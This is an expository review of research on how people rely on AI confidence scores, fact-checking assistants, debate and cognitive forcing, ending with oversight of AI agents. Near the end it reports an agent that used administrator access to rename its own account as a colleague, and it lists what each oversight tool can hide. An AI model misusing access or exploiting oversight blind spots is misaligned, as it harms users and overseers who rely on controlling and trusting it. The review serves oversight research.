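The last policy, hybridization, accepts the AI's judgement where its confidence is high and uses human judgement elsewhere. A good confidence score makes this possible by showing which half a claim belongs to. If the display makes the AI look reliable on both halves, the fact-checker will follow it on every claim and accuracy will drop back to 75%.

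The gain also requires the person to be more accurate than the AI on the second half. If the fact-checker finds the same claims hard as the AI does, and is right on 85% of the first half and 55% of the second, hybridization gives 75% accuracy, the same as always following the AI. People also don't follow such a policy exactly. If the original fact-checker followed the AI on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, accuracy would be about 77%.

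Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared people's choices with a strict version of this policy. They gave 100 people visual puzzles, which were patterns with one panel missing, and chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone solved 24.6%. Those who saw the AI's answer and its probability for every option solved 60.5%, which wasn't significantly more than the groups who saw the answer without probabilities solved.

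The researchers afterwards calculated what would have happened in the group with probabilities if the AI's answer had been used whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have given 69.5%, but the figure is only a benchmark because nobody worked under the rule.

### Measuring reliance

People can reach the same overall accuracy while using an AI in different ways. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. With one display, people are right on 90% of the items the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. With another, the figures are 85% and 50%. Overall accuracy is 78% with both displays, but people avoid more of the AI's errors with the second.

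Researchers therefore split people's accuracy by whether the AI was right. Cohen and colleagues did this for the puzzles and for an experiment in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5:

| Task and support | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
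| Puzzles, with the automatic rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The automatic rule did better because it accepted more correct answers, though it caught slightly fewer errors than people did. In the logic task, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. They seem to have been more cautious in general, though with 20 people per group the difference could be chance. Both logic groups would have done better by accepting every answer, because the AI was right 60% of the time.

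The split doesn't show why people got an item wrong. Someone who fails to correct the AI may have trusted it too much, or may not have known the answer. People working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so 37.5% is a better result than it seems.

Asking for the person's own answer first helps separate these explanations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, count over-reliance when the AI is wrong and the person changes a right answer to a wrong one. They count under-reliance when the AI is right but the person's first and final answers are both wrong. However, committing to an answer first might make people more reluctant to change it.

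The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. If the AI contradicts people's correct answers on ten of 100 items and they abandon five of those answers, the rate is 5% of all items but 50% of the items where the AI contradicted a correct answer.

An average can also hide situations where people rely on the AI badly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by teams of experienced trivia players, who answered first and then saw suggestions from two AIs. The teams' under-reliance rate was 3.9% overall, but it rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with their wrong answer.

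### Whether people learn to correct a misleading score

A badly calibrated score might do little harm if people learned to adjust for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people would learn to do this. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct.

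The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Each person saw one of four kinds of score over 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group:

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
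| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned within minutes to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed confidence score was much harder to correct for. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

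Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that converts the stated confidence, *c*, into the chance the person thinks the AI is right, *v*:

$$\ln\left(\frac{v}{1-v}\right) = b + w\ln\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. People with the overconfident AI began with a *b* of about 0.6 and a *w* of about 0.55, so they read a score of 50% as 65% and 90% as 86%. By the end, *b* was −1.9 and *w* was about 2.8, so they read 50% as 13% and 90% as 99%.

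After each trial, the model compares *v* with what happened and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference. If the overconfident AI made a mistake at 90% confidence on the first trial, *b* would fall from about 0.6 to 0.2. In the reversed group, people who failed to learn barely adjusted *w*, so they ignored the score instead of inverting it.

This is encouraging, but the task made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the pattern could judge 97% correctly. GPT-4.1's confidence scores in the puzzle task described earlier had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and people would need far more examples to learn from a signal that weak. They would also need feedback, but a rater who accepts a wrong date may never find out it was wrong. A model update could also change what the scores mean after people have adjusted to them.

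### When people borrow the AI's confidence

A confidence score may also change how sure people are of themselves. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People on their own were right about 64% of the time.

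People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. It moved back slightly in the final stage but stayed closer than at the start, and their accuracy didn't change. The effect didn't clearly depend on whether the AI advised people, shared the decision or decided while they watched. Telling people after each prediction whether they were right weakened the effect.

Most participants, 201 out of 270, were overconfident but less confident than the AI while they worked with it. Moving their confidence towards the AI's made them even more overconfident. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but 72% confident overestimates their accuracy by 8 percentage points. If their confidence rises to 78%, the gap grows to 14 points. More accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident before working with the AI, but this relationship was no longer detectable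 afterwards.

That matters because confident people are less likely to take advice. In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with the person's own. A very confident AI could therefore make people less willing to take its advice. Consistent with this, among people the AI advised in the income experiment, those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated accepted less of its correct advice, and also less of its wrong advice.

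Li and colleagues point out that some confident people became less sure while some unsure people became more confident, and that a general boost from having an AI's help can't explain both changes. But people with unusually high or low scores also tend to score closer to the middle when measured again. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the shift would have happened without it. A group whose AI had an average confidence of 60% would be especially useful, because their self-confidence should fall if people follow the AI's score.

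### What better calibration changes

If people can't be relied on to correct a score, developers can calibrate it before showing it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibration changes what people do. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain. Another 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five versions of the prediction.

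Calibration reduced the rain model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but it barely changed the correlation between the forecasts and people's decisions. The loan experiment gave a similar result. The correlation rose significantly when the researchers calibrated the predictions and then adjusted them for the way people perceive probabilities. The adjustment comes from prospect theory, in which people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were *w(p)*:

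$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ at 0.71, the value in this study, a 90% chance feels like 79% and a 10% chance feels like 17%. The adjustment reverses this distortion by displaying an 80% chance as more than 90%, so that it feels like 80%.

These results don't show that calibration is useless or that the adjustment improves decisions. A high correlation means that people's choices followed the predictions, which is good only when the predictions are reliable. Correlation is also a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration, because the calibration method kept the forecasts in the same order, and shifting every forecast equally doesn't affect correlation. If calibration lowered every forecast by 15 points and people stopped cancelling picnics unnecessarily, the correlation could stay the same.

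The adjusted number is also wrong if read literally, so it would mislead someone who uses it to calculate a risk or set an alert threshold. Exaggeration may still help people who rely on the AI too little. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people became more accurate when an AI overstated its confidence.

### Low and high scores in cancer diagnosis

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with an AI that was about 81% accurate. Later stages added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within the image.

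Clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when they saw a confidence score below 90% than when they saw no score. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on any of these measures, although the paper's abstract claims that they substantially increased trust.

The paper also concludes that high scores led to over-reliance and made clinicians less accurate, but the evidence for this is doubtful. It reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores, which was significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with low scores, which was not (p = 0.675). Both results can be correct only if the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, yet the paper's estimates for high and low scores are about equally precise on every other measure. Swapping the two p-values would resolve the discrepancy. The significant drop would then be the one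 with low scores, perhaps because the images that the AI was less confident about were harder to diagnose.

The researchers measured cognitive load with one question on mental demand and one on stress. Adding probabilities didn't significantly change either. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the AI also marked the suspected tumour, but the increase was smaller and not significant in the final stage, which displayed even more information. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of each display from that of practice or tiredness.

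### Highlighting doubtful words

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which parts may be wrong. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one, so an interface could point to possible errors by highlighting the tokens with the lowest probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal et al., 2023) tested this with 30 programmers who had to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model.

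An unlikely token can be correct. A programmer could call a running total "total", "sum", "count" or "result", and a model that rates these names equally will give each a probability of 25%. Whichever it picks will look doubtful, although any of them would work. A model can also give a high probability to a mistake. In one task, Codex put the keyword "end" into Python code, where it doesn't belong, and its probabilities gave no sign of the error.

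The researchers compared these highlights with ones that marked the code programmers were most likely to change. They had six other programmers correct each program, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text. Each participant did three tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none, and had up to ten minutes per task.

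| Measure | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People finished significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with unlikely tokens highlighted, and rated the edit highlights more useful. With likely edits highlighted, they also added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in accuracy and workload could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid some of the difference in speed, since 44% of people ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

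The effect of highlighting depended on what was highlighted. People kept 74% of unlikely tokens when these were highlighted, and 77% of the same tokens when nothing was. Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited reduced the share people kept from 54% to 35%. One participant found the unlikely-token highlights so frequent that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The likely-edit highlights came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. A real system wouldn't have this advantage, because it would have to predict edits to code that nobody has checked, so the results show how much well-placed highlights could help. Even good highlights can draw attention away from the rest of the code. In one task, changing only the highlighted character was enough to pass the tests but left an error in a rare case. Three of the nine people with that highlight submitted code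 with this error, as did three of ten with unlikely tokens highlighted and two of eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether highlights made the error more common.

Token probabilities carry some information about errors. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites a study of several language models in which uncertain code tokens were more often wrong. This is compatible with the disappointing results for programmers. For example, if 10% of unlikely tokens and 2% of the others are wrong, an unlikely token is five times as likely to be wrong, but 90% of the highlights on unlikely tokens would still mark correct code.

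Vasconcelos and colleagues generated the code with Codex in June 2022, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes as obvious as using a keyword from another language. But synonyms and variable names remain a problem, because even a better model has several good options to choose from. Researchers now also have to combine token probabilities into a score for each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) averages the logarithms of the token probabilities in each word, converts the result back to a probability and subtracts it from 1. Suppose a model writes "1947" as two tokens, "194" with a probability of 99% and "7" with a probability of 50%. The method gives the year an uncertainty score of 30%, although the token probabilities imply a roughly 50% chance that the year is wrong. The paper's interface shades uncertain words in red and lets people choose the threshold. Someone who found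 the highlights too frequent could raise the threshold, but that wouldn't move the highlights to the right words.

Highlights can also mark evidence instead of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), the model highlights the facts in a question that support its answer. When 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, the highlights made checking faster. These highlights don't depend on token probabilities, so they avoid the problem of synonyms. But a model could still highlight the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

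### Numbers and verbal hedges

An AI can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure" or "this is probably right". Developers can check and correct the calibration of a number more easily than that of a word like "probably", which one reader may take to mean 60% and another 90%. A fixed phrase also uses a threshold the reader didn't choose. If the AI hedges only when its confidence is below 70%, a pharmacist who wants to check anything below 95% gets no warning about an answer with 80% confidence.

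People who work together can overcome some of this vagueness. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people making decisions together mostly settled on a shared set of phrases for their confidence. Someone who uses the same AI every day might similarly learn what its phrases mean, but only if the AI used them consistently and the person found out when it was wrong. Li and colleagues' own experiment used only numbers, and they note that verbal expressions might affect people's self-confidence differently.

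Confidence scores from different AIs need a common calibration before people compare them. In one question from Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, for example, one AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence and another gave the right one with 87%. When teams cited confidence scores as the reason for their choice, they were right only 52.3% of the time. This is weak evidence about scores in general, because teams rarely gave this reason and may have turned to the scores mainly when they had nothing better to go on.

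Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a language model's phrasing doesn't necessarily reflect whether its claims are true, and that a separate model trained to estimate confidence is often better calibrated. The hedges that Poelitz and colleagues based on entropy had a similar weakness, because they made people doubt correct puzzle moves as well as wrong ones.

The main advantage of words is that they can specify what is in doubt. A fact-checker who reads "I'm not sure about the year" knows where to look, but a score of 60% for a whole paragraph doesn't show which part is doubtful. An interface could combine the two, as in "about 60% sure of the year, because two sources disagree". That takes longer to read than a number, and in an answer with 20 claims the reader would need a way to see the most doubtful ones first.

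## What an AI assistant should show a rater

Besides a confidence score, a fact-checking assistant can show a rater quotes from its web searches, its reasoning and its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which of these a rater should see. It combined this assistance with hybridization, in which the AI's confident judgements stood and people checked the rest.

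The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check a sentence in five steps. The model splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotes, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. DxHF splits chatbot responses into claims in a similar way.

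They ran this AI rater 50 times on every sentence. Software discarded badly formatted runs, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs found a sentence accurate, the AI rated it accurate with 61% confidence. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

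The researchers also recruited 475 people online to check the sentences with their own web searches and no AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote for each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same round. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters who were each right 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time, so people probably tended to get the same sentences wrong.

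The AI did better than the majority vote overall, but not on the sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The first row of this table is calculated from the other two:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People's majority correct | Whose rating counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | The AI's |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | People's |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | n/a |

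Using the better rating in each row gives the combined accuracy:

$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} = 0.893$$

Hybridization significantly raised accuracy, from 87.7% to 89.3%. People had to check only 15% of the sentences, and they corrected a net total of about 30.

This method leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. By the same calculation, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked. Even if people had made no mistakes on the other 280, combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Developers could have people check a random sample of the confident ratings to estimate how many are wrong, but that wouldn't correct mistakes outside the sample.

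Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the gain. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. A fairer test would choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure accuracy on another. The method would need a new threshold whenever the AI improved.

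### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

People are more accurate than the AI on the 280 doubtful sentences, so its advice could easily make them worse. But it might still have found a useful web page before drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers tested this by showing raters different parts of its output. Here is what those parts look like for a claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, based on the paper's example:

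| Part of the output | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Search results | The searches the AI made, with links and short extracts |
| Evidence | Selected quotes, such as one saying adults need 40 mg a day and another listing 58.8 mg per 100 g |
| Reasoning | An explanation that 100 g of strawberries provides more than an adult needs in a day |
| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Confidence | "High (95%)" |

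Each of the ten conditions had its own group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't.

Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right, depending on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

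| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The paper gives the overall accuracy without help as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the breakdown in the table, so evidence probably improved accuracy by 6 percentage points rather than 4.

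Verdicts and reasoning helped more than evidence alone when the AI was right, but they led to over-reliance when it was wrong, as did verdicts shown with a confidence score and no reasoning. A verdict on its own had no significant effect when the AI was wrong, but the result was close to the significance cut-off, so it doesn't show that verdicts alone are safe.

The evidence display may have worked better because it saved raters some searching but left the judgement to them. Raters also had good reason to trust the quotes, because software had checked that they matched the web pages word for word. Search results alone had little effect on accuracy (68.7%), so selecting the relevant quotes seems to have mattered.

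The finding that verdicts can cause over-reliance is better supported than the finding that evidence helps. The two displays with both reasoning and verdicts lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, and both p-values were below 0.001. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

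An evidence display can still mislead people, because the AI decides which quotes they see. Suppose five pages confirm a date and one reliable archive contradicts it. An AI that has settled on the date might leave out the archive, and the rater would see only accurate quotations. The raters in these experiments had some protection because they could search for themselves. Their assistant also wasn't trying to deceive them.

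Warnings and money didn't stop over-reliance either. Raters saw a warning that the AI's output could be misleading and its verdicts wrong. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on questions the AI got wrong than those who worked without the AI. With the bonus, even the evidence display no longer had a significant advantage over working alone (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

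All the displays made raters slower, and Jain and colleagues didn't report workload. By the earlier formula for yes/no labels, going from 67.3% to 73.3% accuracy raises the information in each label by about 85%, so the evidence display would give more information per hour unless it nearly doubled the time per sentence.

### What happened as raters gained experience

The groups in that experiment were too small for majority voting to help, so the researchers tested the evidence display again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these ratings with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the human raters had no assistance.

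That comparison mixes the effects of evidence and practice. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the evidence-assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part. Some raters in the later round would have had hours of experience with the task.

A third round showed how much experience could improve raters' accuracy. By then, the raters had practised on this task and on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Without assistance, they were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, almost as often as the people who had used the evidence display in the repeat experiment (75.1%). Across all 1,918 sentences, their individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%.

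| Ratings used for the 280 doubtful sentences, third round | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Hybridization still beat the AI alone, but evidence no longer helped. The full display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

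A more skilled rater loses more accuracy by following an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time. Someone with 74.1% accuracy who copied its verdict on a random 30% of these sentences would drop to 70.0%. That happens to match the result for the full display, but people may not have chosen at random when to follow the AI.

Practice might not explain the whole improvement. Raters averaged about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and 13 in the third, so they may have become more accurate by taking more time. But three of the four groups in the third round had AI assistance, which also slows people down. Comparing unassisted speeds in the two rounds would help show how much of the slowdown came from the assistance.

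These results suggest that developers should keep testing an assistant after they introduce it. They could withhold it from a random share of tasks and compare raters' accuracy with and without it every few months. Otherwise, a team could see its raters improving and credit the assistant, even if they would now be more accurate without it.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should build human learning into their experiments. An assistant could, for example, show its evidence first and explain its verdict only after the rater has answered. The rater could then learn from the explanation without it influencing that answer, but they could also adopt the AI's mistakes.

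### Showing two opposed arguments

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Each side is meant to point out the other's mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment, showing people two opposed arguments caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. Accuracy on the 280 sentences was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than when people worked alone.

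This was a weak form of debate. Neither argument replied to the other, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both answers. Raters also had to read twice as much text as with the next-longest display, and they may have ignored it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used shorter arguments, giving each AI debater three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

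Accuracy started low partly because the researchers chose topics and statements so that about half the judges would begin with a mistaken belief. The final accuracy is also less impressive than the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing between two answers.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate on topics they knew little about, while Jain and colleagues compared debate with having people search the web themselves, which is a harder standard to beat. Debate may be more useful when the AI systems have information that the person can't easily look up.

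*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate may help because an opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

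None of these studies compared a short debate with a plain list of evidence on the same questions. The list would be quicker to read, so a debate would need to expose more errors to justify the extra time.

### Why people and AI together can do worse than AI alone

The DeepMind results are unusual because people and the AI together did better than either did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

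Adding AI improved people's performance by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) reports that in one task, spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. A designer who compared only the last two figures would conclude that the system worked well, even though the AI alone was more accurate.

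Combinations of people and AI did better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. They also did better on tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. Fact-checking isn't a creative task, and the AI was better at it overall, so combining the two seemed unlikely to help in the DeepMind experiments. Hybridization addressed this by picking out sentences on which people were better.

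Most of those 106 experiments used older kinds of AI. In a follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
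| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but the second comparison uses only 171 of those results because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they call for larger independent audits.

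Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in the new analysis. That fits with hybridization, where each party decides different sentences, and with the evidence display, where the AI searches and the person judges. But experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The results also varied widely between studies, so a developer can't use the averages to predict how well a particular interface will work.

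A single measure of performance can miss what people contribute. CriticGPT, an OpenAI system, wrote critiques of computer code to help people find bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

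People working with the AI caught about as many bugs as the AI did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. If the AI alone reports 80 real bugs and 40 invented ones, and the team reports 80 real bugs and 20 invented ones, the team saves a programmer from investigating 20 false reports. Whether that is worth a reviewer's time depends on how long the reports take to investigate.

Unlike a verdict, a critique also points to something the rater can check. For example, a rater may need only seconds to confirm a comment that line 12 divides by zero. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. So one well-chosen quote may be more useful to a fact-checker than a long explanation.

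### Asking people to think before they see the answer

An interface can also interrupt raters' quick reactions so that they think a problem through, which is called cognitive forcing. For example, it might show the AI's verdict only after the rater has given their own judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

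The researchers compared three forms of cognitive forcing. People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure, or worked without AI. This table covers the first part of the task, finding the ingredient:

| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
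|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the advice works better than waiting for it or asking for it.

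Overall accuracy hardly changed because cognitive forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% with an immediate suggestion to about 67% with cognitive forcing. If the effects were the same for other AIs, cognitive forcing would improve overall accuracy only for AIs that were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

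This makes it better suited to doubtful cases than to routine ones. The same effects would add 4 to 5 percentage points on the low-confidence DeepMind sentences, where the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time, and subtract about 3 on the high-confidence ones. This estimate is rough, because choosing ingredients is very different from checking facts, but it suggests interrupting people selectively.

It is less clear how much effort cognitive forcing adds. People found the system significantly more complex with it, but they didn't find the task more difficult. Those answers don't measure the added time, which depends on the design. Fact-checkers in the ten-condition experiment averaged about 14 ratings an hour. At that rate, a 30-second wait on each sentence would take up about seven minutes of the hour, unless they used the wait to start their own search.

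Cognitive forcing may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly improved complete answers only for people who scored high on this measure. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, with high scorers rising from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the harder second step, choosing the best replacement.

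Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, in which three kinds of it failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise cognitive load and make people perform worse.

Developers can test the method on their own raters by planting errors in the AI's advice. *EduPanel* (2026) does this with 12 experts who score teaching videos. They score first, then see the AI's scores and reasons and can revise their own. Some of the AI's scores are deliberately wrong by at least two points, and the experts don't know which ones. To find out whether scoring first makes a difference, another group would need to see the AI's scores from the start.

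## Reviewing and interrupting AI agents

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to follow dozens of linked steps, some of which send messages, spend money or delete files, whereas a fact-checker judges one sentence at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

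Overseers have several tools for catching this kind of mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that includes most of them:

| Tool | When people use it | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Before the agent starts | The steps it intends to take | Obstacles it meets later and choices within each step |
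| Live view | While it works | The current page and action | Its reasons, and anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Approval prompt | Before a single action | The action it wants to take | How the action fits with earlier steps |
| Agent trace | During or after the run | Past steps and screenshots | Errors buried in a long record, and places the agent never looked |
| Final check | After the run | The result and a summary | Assumptions behind the result, and harm already done |

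In the Alex Turner case, the plan could have been as harmless as "ask Alex where the code is". A live view would have shown the agent renaming the account, but only to someone watching at that moment. A final check would have come 22 minutes later, when the account was still renamed.

### Watching an agent live

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested live oversight on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to advertising. Participants did some tasks themselves. In others, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause it or skip ahead to show that they disagreed.

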